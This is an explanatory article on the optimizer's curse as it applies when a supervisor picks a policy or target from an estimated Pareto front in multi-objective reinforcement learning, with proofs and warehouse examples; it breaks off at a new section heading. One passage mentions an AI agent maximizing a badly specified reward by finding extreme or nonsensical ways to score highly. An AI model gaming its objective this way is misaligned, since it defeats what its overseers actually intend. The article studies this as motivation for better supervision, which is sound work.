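# The optimizer's curse when a supervisor chooses a target from an estimated set of attainable outcomes

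## What is a map of attainable outcomes, and how does a supervisor choose from it?

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated. The effect matters for a way of directing AI agents without anyone writing a reward function, in which a supervisor (a person or an organization) picks an outcome from an outcome map. The map is an estimate of the outcomes the agent could bring about. If it contains errors, the most attractive outcome on it will usually seem attractive partly because of them.

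### Policies, value vectors and the Pareto front

A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. In a warehouse it might settle how fast the robots drive and how much room they leave around people. An objective is one measured aspect of what follows, such as throughput or safety. Run a policy many times, average the results on each objective, and the list of averages approaches the policy's value vector. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it as an expected sum of rewards:

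$$V(\pi) = E_{\pi}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_1$ is the vector of rewards at the first step, with one number for each objective, $r_2$ is the vector at the second step, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, and $E_{\pi}$ averages over everything left to chance when the agent follows the policy, including where it starts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, $V$ is a single number, so any two policies can be ranked. When $V$ is a vector, some pairs of policies can't be ranked because each policy is better on a different objective.

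One value vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose policy A scores 8 on throughput and 4 on safety, B scores 6 and 7, C scores 5 and 6, and D scores 7 and 5. B dominates C, but none of A, B and D dominates another. If the agent tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between A and B, however, it averages 7 on throughput and 5.5 on safety, which dominates D.

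The attainable set contains every value vector that some available policy or random mixture of policies actually achieves. Its Pareto front consists of the vectors in the set for which no objective can be improved without making another worse. In the example, the front is the straight line from A to B. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proves that in a finite world where no situation recurs, the attainable set is always convex, with flat sides and no dents, and each corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy.

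The coin-tossing agent's scores of 7 and 5.5 are averages, and no single day produces them. Value vectors therefore suit a supervisor who cares about long-run averages. Hayes and colleagues compare a commuter whose employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival with one who is fined each time. The second commuter has to judge every journey separately and then average those judgments, which can lead to a different policy.

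To choose among value vectors, the supervisor needs preferences. A utility function expresses these by giving each vector a single number for how much the supervisor likes it. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. With weight $w$ on throughput and $1-w$ on safety, A is worth $4+4w$ and B is worth $7-w$, so the supervisor prefers B when $w$ is below $0.6$ and A when it is above.

### Why choose from a set instead of writing a reward?

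Engineers usually choose how to weight the objectives before they know which outcomes are attainable. They combine the objectives into one scalar reward, train the agent, and adjust the weights until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind because the engineers see only the policies produced by the few sets of weights they tried.

Weights also give a supervisor poor control over outcomes. In the warehouse, moving $w$ from 0.59 to 0.61 lowers safety by three units. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) warn in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that small changes in the weights can induce drastically different policies. Large changes in the weights can also make little difference. Hayes and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated dam thirty times, with weights on flood risk and unmet water demand drawn from the whole range, and the great majority of the runs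 ended up near the same compromise. An algorithm designed to spread its policies out covered much more of the trade-off in a single training run.

An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir is guessing both what the government prefers and what outcomes those weights will produce. Asking the government for its weights beforehand may not help much. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they face the choice. If the preferences change later, a supervisor with a set of policies can switch to another one, whereas a single-reward agent would need new training.

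Separate objectives also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. An agent with a scalar reward can only report that swerving scored 3.451 lower. An agent with separate objectives might answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then say that the 0.5% is wrong, which would be an error in the estimate, or accept it and say that bumping the dog matters less than the vase, which would be an error in the utility function.

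Some of the interest comes from AI safety. Dima and colleagues worry that an agent maximizing a badly specified scalar will find extreme or nonsensical ways to score highly, so they prefer to give it acceptable ranges for several measures. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) attributes the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness or reasoning ability that can come with training a model to be safer, to the use of a single scalar. That seems somewhat hasty, because if safety and helpfulness really compete, a set of policies lets the supervisor see the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

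When the objectives are goods with market prices, a weighted sum is the right utility function, and if the prices are known and steady, the supervisor needs only one policy rather than a set. Sets are also hard to read. Osika and colleagues note that with five objectives, an algorithm may return hundreds of candidates. Even an accurate value vector does not fully describe a policy. Mone and colleagues built a small game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it, with treasures on both sides of the map. Neighboring policies on the Pareto front may send the submarine in opposite directions, and a naval commander could not tell from the two scores that one of the routes ran through foreign waters.

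### Learn a set, show it, let a person choose

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has a standard procedure for this, which Hayes and colleagues call the decision support scenario. Designers first gather what they know about the supervisor's preferences and decide whether random mixtures are acceptable (patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine). This information determines which policies are worth finding. An algorithm learns those policies, and the supervisor looks at their value vectors and picks one policy for the agent to carry out.

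Pinterest uses a version of an outcome map. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps to order the items on a user's home feed. An existing model predicts how the user will respond to each item, and a weighted sum of those predictions determines the order. For each request, the agent sets two of the weights, choosing from 49 possible pairs of values. A single setting controls how far it favours views of related items over saves. The team trained the agent once and then tried 25 values of the setting, each of which yields a different policy. Using a week of logged traffic held out from training, they estimated how much each policy would change saves and related views compared with the existing system, and discarded the dominated policies. The estimates for the remaining policies form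 the map, and managers choose from it by changing the setting, without retraining the agent.

The team also tried three of the policies on live users for two weeks:

| Policy | Saves, estimated | Saves, live | Related views, estimated | Related views, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| Balanced | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| Favours related views | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

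Four of the six live results fell short of their estimates. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the correlation between estimated and live results, which was 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related views. Correlations across only three policies are weak evidence, and they would be just as high if every estimate were too high by the same amount. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the optimizer's curse, because the estimates counted at most one save per request and the live test took place later, when users may have behaved differently.

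Some research systems now train agents before anyone chooses the objectives. In *From Reward-Free Pretraining to Pareto Fronts*, Azmani, Nowé and Rădulescu (2026) train one agent without any reward, so it learns only how its actions lead to later situations. When someone supplies objectives, the system tries many weightings of them, looks for the best available behaviour under each, records that behaviour's value vector and keeps the vectors that no other dominates. The researchers tested this on the standard version of the submarine game, whose true front has ten points. On the layout used for training, the method recovered 84% of the front on average with 41 weightings and 94% with 121. So a map can miss attainable outcomes as well as give wrong values, and a supervisor cannot pick a policy the map leaves out.

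### Picking a policy or naming a target

A supervisor can choose from a map in two ways, which lead to different errors. The first way is to pick a listed policy, as Pinterest's managers do. The agent runs that policy, and the supervisor receives its true value vector, even if the map showed a different one.

The supervisor may instead name a point or region of the map as a target and leave the agent to find behaviour that reaches it. Hayes and colleagues describe a method called Q-steering, in which the user marks a point and the agent switches between ready-made policies to bring its average reward as close to that point as possible. The user can look at the rewards from those policies and move the target.

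Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2025), in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, use a target region to control a building's heating, ventilation and humidity. From time to time, the agent finds the point in the region nearest to its average reward vector so far, then maximizes reward in that direction until the next check. The direction sets the weights on the objectives, so nobody has to tune them. Reaching the region depends on a condition that goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell. From any average outside the region, the agent must be able to secure rewards that pull the average towards it, whatever the weather and the occupants do. Misra and colleagues prove that the agent's eventual distance from the region is no greater than the amount by which it keeps missing that condition. Dima and colleagues also plan for a target region,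 but from a known model of the environment.

If the target lies outside the attainable set, no policy can reach it, and the outcome depends on what the agent does instead. An agent that minimizes distance to the target will end at the nearest attainable point, which may belong to a policy the supervisor never considered.

### Errors in the map, and twenty warehouse policies

An estimate on the map is the true value plus noise and systematic error. Noise averages to zero over repeated measurements. If one simulated day in the warehouse gives a safety score with a standard deviation of 3, the average of nine independent days has a standard deviation of 1. Systematic error remains after averaging. If the simulated workers never step off the marked paths, the safety score is too high every day, and simulating more days will not correct it. A systematic error that is the same for every policy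 shifts the whole map without changing the ranking. One that varies between policies makes the supervisor more likely to choose those with the largest overestimates. Hayes and colleagues caution that learned value vectors can contain both kinds of error.

Noise alone is enough to produce the curse, and an example with twenty warehouse policies, numbered 1 to 20, isolates its effect. Policy $i$ has a true throughput of $i$ and a true safety score of $21-i$, in common units. The policies and their mixtures therefore lie on a straight line from (1, 20) to (20, 1), and no policy dominates another. The supervisor weights the objectives equally, so utility is throughput plus safety, which is 21 for every policy. Because every policy is equally good, any disappointment has to come from the estimates.

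The map's estimates of the twenty value vectors have independent, normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for throughput and 3 for safety. The two variances add in a policy's estimated utility, so the noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}\approx 3.16$, most of it from safety.

Suppose policy 7, truly at (7, 14), appears on the map at (7.8, 18.1), and its total of 25.9 is the highest of the twenty. The overestimate of the chosen point is its estimated value minus its true value, here 4.9. The expected disappointment is the average overestimate over many such maps. The supervisor gets a utility of 21 whether they pick policy 7 or name (7.8, 18.1) as the target, but the outcomes differ. Picking policy 7 gives (7, 14), with 4.1 of the 4.9 shortfall in safety. Naming the target, with an agent that gets as close to it as it can, gives (5.35, 15.65),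 a mixture of policies 5 and 6 that falls short by 2.45 on each objective.

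## Why does the option with the highest estimate disappoint on average?

In the warehouse example, policy 7 had the highest estimated utility on the map, 25.9, but its true utility was 21. If someone reran the simulations many times with fresh noise, the highest estimate would average about 26.9, and the supervisor would still get 21 every time. The expected disappointment is therefore about 5.9, more than the 4.9 in this case, even though each of the twenty estimates is right on average.

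### Investment projects and new hires

Keith Brown described this pattern in company budgets in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects* (1974). As Thaler (1988) recounts in *The Winner's Curse*, Brown considered a firm that funds only a few of the many projects it looks at. The funded projects tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, explains this as regression to the mean. A project can look unusually profitable because it is good or because its profit was overestimated, so overestimates are more common among the projects that look best. Underestimated projects mostly go unfunded, so nobody learns that they would have beaten their forecasts.

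Harrison and March, in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), extended the point to decisions in general. They defined "postdecision surprise" as the difference between a decision's actual and estimated results, and showed that it tends to be unpleasant when uncertainty is high or there are many options. Thaler applies this to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its choice will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

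People who don't know about this effect look for other explanations. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies, 80% of whom thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Some blamed deliberate exaggeration, and about as many blamed inexperience. Both may well have contributed, but approved projects would have disappointed even if the forecasters had been honest and experienced.

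Smith and Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse and proved it for any set of unbiased estimates. They argued that decision analysts had not properly appreciated it, and that repeated disappointments might be one reason executives distrust formal analysis.

### The proof

Suppose there are $n$ options, and option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and an estimated value $\hat\mu_i$. Smith and Winkler define the true value as the expected value or utility that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a $50,000 study when finding the true value would cost millions.

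The estimates are unbiased if $E[\hat\mu_i]=\mu_i$ for every option, where $E$ averages over the noise while the true values stay fixed. Let $b$ be the option with the highest true value and $c$ the chosen option, the one with the highest estimate. The noise can change $c$ but not $b$. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in three steps.

1. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so $\hat\mu_c \ge \hat\mu_b$ whatever the noise.
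2. Averaging both sides gives $E[\hat\mu_c] \ge E[\hat\mu_b]$, and $E[\hat\mu_b]=\mu_b$ because the estimates are unbiased.
3. No option is truly better than $b$, so $\mu_b \ge \mu_c$ whatever the noise, and therefore $\mu_b \ge E[\mu_c]$.

Together these give

$$E[\hat\mu_c] \;\ge\; \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_c].$$

On average the highest estimate is at least as high as the best true value, which is at least as high as the true value of the option chosen. The expected disappointment, $E[\hat\mu_c-\mu_c]$, therefore can't be negative.

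The estimate of $c$ is biased upward, even though each individual option's estimate is unbiased when averaged over all draws of the noise. Which option is $c$ varies from draw to draw, and an option becomes $c$ partly because its error is favourable.

The argument doesn't require normal errors, independent errors or equally noisy estimates. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment*, add that expected disappointment is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of choosing the wrong option. It is zero if the best option is certain to have the highest estimate, because then the errors don't affect which option is chosen and the estimate of $b$ is right on average.

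*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest average estimate. It also relates the bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model chosen for having the best fit to its training data tends to do worse on new data.

### Optimism and wrong choices

The best true value, $\mu_b$, sits in the middle of the inequality, so it divides the expected disappointment into two parts:

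$$E[\hat\mu_c-\mu_c] \;=\; \underbrace{\big(E[\hat\mu_c]-\mu_b\big)}_{\text{optimism about the best option}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(\mu_b-E[\mu_c]\big)}_{\text{loss from choosing a worse one}}$$

Optimism is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds, on average, the best value available. The loss, which statisticians often call regret, is what the supervisor gives up by not always choosing the best option. Neither part of the disappointment can be negative. The distinction matters because the best way to correct the estimates depends on whether the decision maker wants an accurate value for the winner or low regret, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows for randomized experiments.

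In the warehouse, the policies are all equally good, so the loss is zero and the whole 5.9 is optimism. The noise still spreads the twenty estimates around 21, and the supervisor takes the highest one.

This disappointment is harmless only while the supervisor has to pick one of the twenty, since a perfect map would not then have led to a better outcome. Suppose instead that the supervisor can keep the warehouse's present human crew, which has a known utility of 24. The highest estimate will exceed 24 on about 98% of maps, and each time the supervisor replaces the crew, the warehouse loses 3 units. The overestimate causes this loss because the supervisor uses it to decide whether to adopt any new policy. Rasmusen similarly argues that a manager should adopt a new project only if it looks better than the status quo by some margin, because the status quo's value is known and doesn't regress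 to the mean.

### More options, more disappointment

When all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the expected disappointment depends only on the number of options and the standard deviation of the noise. The highest estimate lies below a given level only if all $n$ estimates do, so if each has probability $F$ of lying below it, the highest has probability $F^n$. Each estimate has an even chance of being too low, so the highest is too low one time in eight with three options and about once in a million maps with the twenty policies.

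The average of the highest error has no simple formula for general $n$, but it is easy to compute. Smith and Winkler report its value for up to ten options, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a fitted curve for more than ten. The last column shows this average multiplied by the warehouse's standard deviation of 3.16.

| Equally good options | Expected highest error, in standard deviations | Expected disappointment in warehouse units |
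|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.9 |

Most of the damage comes early. Ten options already produce more than half the disappointment of a hundred. A short argument shows why growth is so slow. Let $M$ be the highest of $n$ standard normal errors. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{\,t\,E[M]} \;\le\; E\big[e^{\,tM}\big] \;\le\; n\,e^{\,t^2/2}.$$

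The first step is Jensen's inequality again. The second holds because $e^{tM}$ is the largest of $n$ positive numbers, so it can't exceed their sum, and each of them averages $e^{t^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $E[M]\le (\ln n)/t + t/2$, and the choice $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

$$E[M]\;\le\;\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

The bound is loose for small $n$. With a hundred options, the bound is 3.03 and the true value is 2.51. With ten billion, the bound is 6.79, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a true value of about 6.45. The bound doubles when the number of options is raised to the fourth power.

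When the options really differ, a longer list usually contains better ones, so the expected disappointment is not a reason to consider fewer. Suppose, in Thaler's hiring example, that the true quality of job candidates varies as much as the noise in their interviews, with both normally distributed. On average, half of the top candidate's apparent lead over the average candidate is then real. Going from ten candidates to a hundred raises the average true quality of the person hired from 1.09 to 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected disappointment rises by the same amount.

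### Options that really differ

For a given amount of noise, the expected disappointment is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is far better than the rest, it nearly always has the highest estimate, and that estimate is then close to unbiased. Smith and Winkler measured how quickly the disappointment shrinks as the true values of three evenly spaced options move apart. Each estimate is unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and a separation of 1.0 puts the true values at −1, 0 and 1.

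Smith and Winkler's published disappointment figures were wrong. A consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the problem, and their *Correction* (2007) traced it to an error in their simulation. Some of the corrected rows follow.

| Separation | Expected disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Best option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
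| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The theorem is unaffected, and disappointment still falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the first version suggested. Reducing it to a tenth of the noise's standard deviation requires a separation of 2.6 rather than 1.6. The old numbers still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's lecture notes.

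The two-part split probably explains the mistake. At a separation of 1.0, the supervisor picks the middle option about 22% of the time, losing one unit, and the worst about 5% of the time, losing two. The average loss is therefore about 0.32. Subtracting it from the corrected figure of 0.54 leaves 0.22 of optimism, which matches the original paper. The other rows also fit to within rounding and simulation error. It therefore looks as if the original simulation compared the highest estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the true value of the chosen one. If so, the 2006 column is correct for optimism alone, and the correction adds the loss.

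Choosing the best option most of the time also gives only limited protection against disappointment. At a separation of 1.0, the supervisor chooses the best option 73% of the time. In those cases, the option's estimate is still about 0.34 too high on average, because the supervisor is more likely to choose it when its error is favourable. The average overestimate is about 0.98 when the supervisor chooses the middle option and about 1.6 when the choice is the worst option.

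More precise estimates reduce the expected disappointment in two ways. They increase the separation between options, which is measured relative to the noise, and they shrink the standard deviation in which the disappointment is measured. For the three options at a separation of 1.0, halving the noise raises the separation to 2.0, where the expected disappointment is 0.21 standard deviations instead of 0.54. Each standard deviation is also half as large, so the disappointment falls to about 0.11 of the original standard deviations, about a fifth of what it was.

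### Shared errors

So far the errors have been independent, but in practice they often aren't. Smith and Winkler mention an oil company comparing several ways to develop one field. Every estimate relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, and if that guess is too high, all the plans look too good. The error doesn't favour any plan over the others, so choosing the highest estimate doesn't select for it.

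They illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overestimated by $0.75-0.25=0.5$ units on average. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, the supervisor picks that option, and the overestimate is one unit.

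For any number of equally good options with normal errors of equal size, a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of errors multiplies the expected disappointment by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all twenty warehouse policies, the expected disappointment falls by half, from 5.9 to about 3.0. The shared error can still make any single map badly wrong, but on average it doesn't make the options look better than they are.

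A systematic error shared by all the estimates adds its full amount to the expected disappointment. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example in which every estimate is 0.5 standard deviations too high, in addition to random noise. With four equally good options, the expected disappointment is 1.53 standard deviations, of which 0.5 comes from the systematic error and 1.03 from selection. With ten options, selection accounts for about 75% of the total.

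A decision maker who looks back only at the chosen options can easily misjudge how much of the disappointment came from systematic error and how much from the optimizer's curse. In one simulation, systematic error caused 44% of the disappointment, but a standard regression on the chosen options attributed all of it to systematic error. Separating the two causes also requires the estimates for the rejected options.

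Vilkkumaa and Liesiö had such data for 5,610 highway contracts that California awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. They treated each bid as an estimate of what the project would cost the state, so the danger is an estimate that is too low. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the state paid $27.65 billion. The researchers estimated the systematic error separately from 131 projects that had only one bid, and so no selection, and found it was small, with bids about 2.7% too low. They attributed 24% of the $2.77 billion overrun to systematic error and 67% to selection, and left 9% unexplained.

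I would not rely on the exact shares, because the 95% interval for systematic error is 0 to 45%, and the method assumes that a lone bidder makes the same kind of errors as one with rivals. But the interval for selection is 49% to 82%, so under this model, selection was probably the larger cause.

### Unequal noise and heavy tails

Choosing the highest estimate favours options whose values are poorly known. Suppose twenty equally good options have equally noisy estimates, so that the expected disappointment is 1.87 standard deviations of the noise. If ten of the estimates become exact and the noise variance of the other ten doubles, the average variance stays the same. But the highest estimate then belongs to one of the noisy ten in all but about one case in a thousand, and the expected disappointment rises to 2.18 of the original standard deviations.

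Removing a known bias without reducing the noise can also increase the loss. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö describe ten options that vary widely in true value and have fairly precise estimates that are all too high by 2. Another ten vary little in true value and have almost unbiased but extremely noisy estimates. The best option is probably one of the first ten, but the highest estimate usually belongs to one of the second ten. Subtracting the known bias from every estimate mostly lowers the precise ones, so the true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.40 on average. The Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler propose also adjusts each estimate for its own noise.

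The slow growth with the number of options also depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. Huge errors are far more common when the distribution has heavy tails. Watkins, of San José State University, notes that when the variance is infinite, the expected maximum becomes extremely sensitive to the sample size. For example, if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks only like $1/x^2$, the expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of $n$. Going from ten options to a thousand then makes the disappointment about ten times larger, whereas with normal errors it only about doubles. If a supervisor has a long list of options and a few estimates are wildly wrong, the supervisor will tend to pick an option whose estimate is far too high.

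### The winner's curse in auctions

The better-known winner's curse disappoints the winning bidder, rather than the buyer as in the highway auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971 after looking at poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth about the same to all of them, and each has its own estimate of the oil. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and its estimate is probably too high.

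Thaler describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

Thaler separates two versions of the winner's curse. In the first, the winner pays more than the object is worth. In the second, the object is worth less than the winner estimated, though the winner may still make a profit. The second version has the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse, except that many people estimate the value of one object instead of one person estimating the values of many. Recent work often calls the optimizer's curse the winner's curse too, as in the title of *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026).

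The auction curse occurs only when there are competitors, and a bidder who understands it can bid less, which lowers the price but sometimes means losing the auction to someone more optimistic. A supervisor choosing from a map has no rivals and pays no price. Lowering all twenty warehouse estimates by 5.9 would make the highest one right on average, but the supervisor would still choose the same policy.

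## How does the same bias distort a whole estimated Pareto front?

A supervisor who has fixed weights for the objectives can turn every value vector on the map into one score. The proof for single estimates then applies to that score, so the best score on the map is too high on average, whatever the weights are. The size of the overestimate, and which objective it affects, depend on the weights and the noise.

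### How noise pushes the front outward

The derivation below is new here, though every step in it is standard. Policy $i$ has the true value vector $V_i$ and the estimate $\hat V_i = V_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a vector of errors, one for each objective, that average to zero. For weights $w$, the weighted score $w\cdot V_i$ multiplies each objective's value by its weight and adds up the results. Let $h(w)$ be the best true score and $\hat h(w)$ the best score on the map:

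$$h(w)=\max_i\, w\cdot V_i, \qquad \hat h(w)=\max_i\, w\cdot \hat V_i .$$

If policy $b$ has the best true score, then $\hat h(w)\ge w\cdot\hat V_b$ whatever the noise, and the right-hand side averages $h(w)$. Therefore

$$E\big[\hat h(w)\big]\;\ge\; h(w)\qquad\text{for every fixed } w.$$

Random mixtures of policies don't change this, because a mixture's score is an average of its members' scores and can't exceed the best of them.

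The convex hull of a set of points consists of the points and all their mixtures, and $h$ is its support function. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) states that one convex set lies inside another exactly when its support function is no greater than the other's in every direction. *Non-deterministic inference using random set models* (2018) states that the support function of an average random set is the average of the support functions. Together with the earlier inequality, these two facts imply that the estimated hull, averaged over many maps, contains the whole attainable set.

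In the warehouse, an equal mixture of policies 5 and 6 has a true value of (5.5, 15.5). The map's estimate of that mixture lies inside the estimated hull whatever the noise, and it averages (5.5, 15.5) over many maps. The same reasoning applies to every other attainable point, so the average hull contains all of them.

Any one map can still fall short of the true front in places. The next table gives the size of the push in the warehouse for three sets of weights, calculated from the noise described earlier (standard deviations of 1 for throughput and 3 for safety).

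| What the supervisor weights | Best attainable score | Average best score on the map | Maps whose best score is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput only | 20 | 20.2 | 41% |
| Safety only | 20 | 22.0 | 17% |
| Both equally | 21 | 26.9 | about one in a million |

Throughput estimates are fairly precise compared with the one-unit steps between policies, so a supervisor who wants only throughput is rarely misled by much. Safety estimates are noisier, so any of several policies with high true safety could have the highest estimate. When the two goals are weighted equally, all twenty policies have the same true score, and the chosen policy's score is overestimated the most.

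The noise also makes the estimated front bulge in the middle, although the true front is a straight line. With equal weights, the chosen point appears on average at about (11.1, 15.8), while the true outcomes of the chosen policies average (10.5, 10.5). A supervisor could easily conclude from the bulge that moderate policies are better than the extremes, when they are worth no more.

### Which objective takes the overestimate?

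The expected disappointment of 5.9 in the warehouse is a total over both objectives. To divide it between them, suppose each policy's errors are normal with covariance matrix $S$ and independent of the other policies' errors. The diagonal of $S$ holds the error variance for each objective, and the other entries describe how errors in different objectives move together. A policy's weighted error then has variance $w^{\top}Sw$, which is $1+9=10$ in the warehouse.

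1. If $n$ policies tie in true weighted score, the supervisor chooses the one with the highest weighted error. That error averages $e_n\sqrt{w^{\top}Sw}$, where $e_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ standard normal errors, 1.87 for twenty policies.
2. When a policy's weighted error is known to be $s$, its error vector averages $s\,Sw/(w^{\top}Sw)$. This is the usual regression formula for normal variables.
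3. Replacing $s$ with its average for the chosen policy $c$ gives

$$E[\varepsilon_c]\;=\;e_n\,\frac{Sw}{\sqrt{w^{\top}Sw}} .$$

For the warehouse, $Sw$ is $(1, 9)$, and the formula gives an expected error of 0.59 on throughput and 5.3 on safety. Safety accounts for 90% of the overestimate because the overestimate is divided in proportion to variance. The noise on safety has three times the standard deviation of the noise on throughput, and therefore nine times the variance.

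Without the tie, the expected disappointment is smaller, but the second step still holds, so the disappointment splits between the objectives by the same rule. For example, if the supervisor doubles the weight on throughput, the twenty policies no longer tie, and safety accounts for 9/13 (69%) of the weighted overestimate.

But near-ties are common on Pareto fronts. Policies along a flat side tie exactly for a supervisor whose weights match its slope. Where the front curves smoothly, policies close to the best one are almost as good, because the loss grows with the square of the distance along the front. More data reduces the bias slowly in these cases. *Valuing Winners* shows that the bias for two tied options falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

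Correlated errors can hide the bias. On simulated days when the robots happen to leave people more room, throughput might fall and safety rise. If the two errors have a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives an expected error of −0.35 on throughput and 5.3 on safety. On average, the chosen policy then moves slightly more goods than the map showed and is much less safe than it showed. A manager who checked only throughput after the launch would think the estimates had been cautious.

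Breeders use the same algebra to predict gains they want. *Phenotypic and genetic analysis of energy partitioning and feed efficiency* (Sonesson, Difford and colleagues, 2026) ranks Atlantic salmon by a weighted index of measured traits. Its formula for the gain in each trait multiplies the strength of selection by the covariances and the weights, then divides by the standard deviation of the index. *Identification of Spring Wheat with Superior Agronomic Performance under Contrasting Nitrogen Managements* applies an equivalent formula to wheat. Some of what a breeder selects is genetic, so the offspring inherit it, but the supervisor's apparent gain is all error when the policies have the same true score.

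Breeding the salmon for growth also tends to raise their feed efficiency, even if nobody selects for it directly, because the two traits have a genetic correlation of 0.68. In the same way, an objective to which the supervisor gives no weight can be overestimated if its errors correlate with those of an objective that does have weight.

These figures apply when the supervisor picks a listed policy. If the supervisor instead names the chosen point as a target, the same 5.9 splits evenly between the two objectives, about 2.95 each, unless the target is near an end of the line.

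### Weights that form while the supervisor looks

So far, the supervisor has fixed the weights before seeing the map. But people often seem to work out their preferences only when facing the choice. A supervisor who does this chooses both the weights and the policy from the same noisy estimates, so favourable errors can influence the result in more ways.

To compare different weights fairly, scale each set so that its squares add up to one. On any given map, the gap $\hat h(w)-h(w)$ is large for some weights and small or negative for others. A supervisor with fixed weights faces the average gap for those weights. If the map draws the supervisor towards the weights with the largest gap, the relevant figure is

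$$E\Big[\max_w\big(\hat h(w)-h(w)\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_w\,E\big[\hat h(w)-h(w)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the largest gap on a map is at least as big as the gap for any weights fixed in advance. The Hausdorff distance between the sets, which is the farthest that any point of one lies from the other, is an upper limit on the gap. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, this distance equals the largest difference between the two sets' support functions over all directions. Flexible weights can therefore expose the supervisor to the worst error anywhere on the front, rather than only to the errors in one direction.

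Suppose that twenty new policies have the same true values as the present human crew, whose value vector is known, and that the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of 1 on both objectives. Any apparent improvement over the crew is then due to noise. With fixed weights, the policy with the highest estimate appears to beat the crew by 1.87 on average. If the supervisor looks for the policy and the non-negative weights that together show the largest improvement, the average rises to 2.27, about a fifth more.

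The effect can be larger when the noise differs between objectives. In the original warehouse, a supervisor who starts out caring only about throughput faces an average gap of 0.23. If they decide to weight safety equally because of the bulge in the middle of the front, the average gap rises to 4.2 on the same scale, because the map is least reliable at those weights.

This is close to a worst case. The supervisor can also learn something true from a map, such as the rough range of safety scores. If the supervisor's new weights come from that, or from a conversation with warehouse staff, they depend little on the map's errors and are nearly as safe as weights fixed beforehand. The danger is greatest when the supervisor changes the weights because of a single attractive point.

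### Exclusion, inclusion and selection

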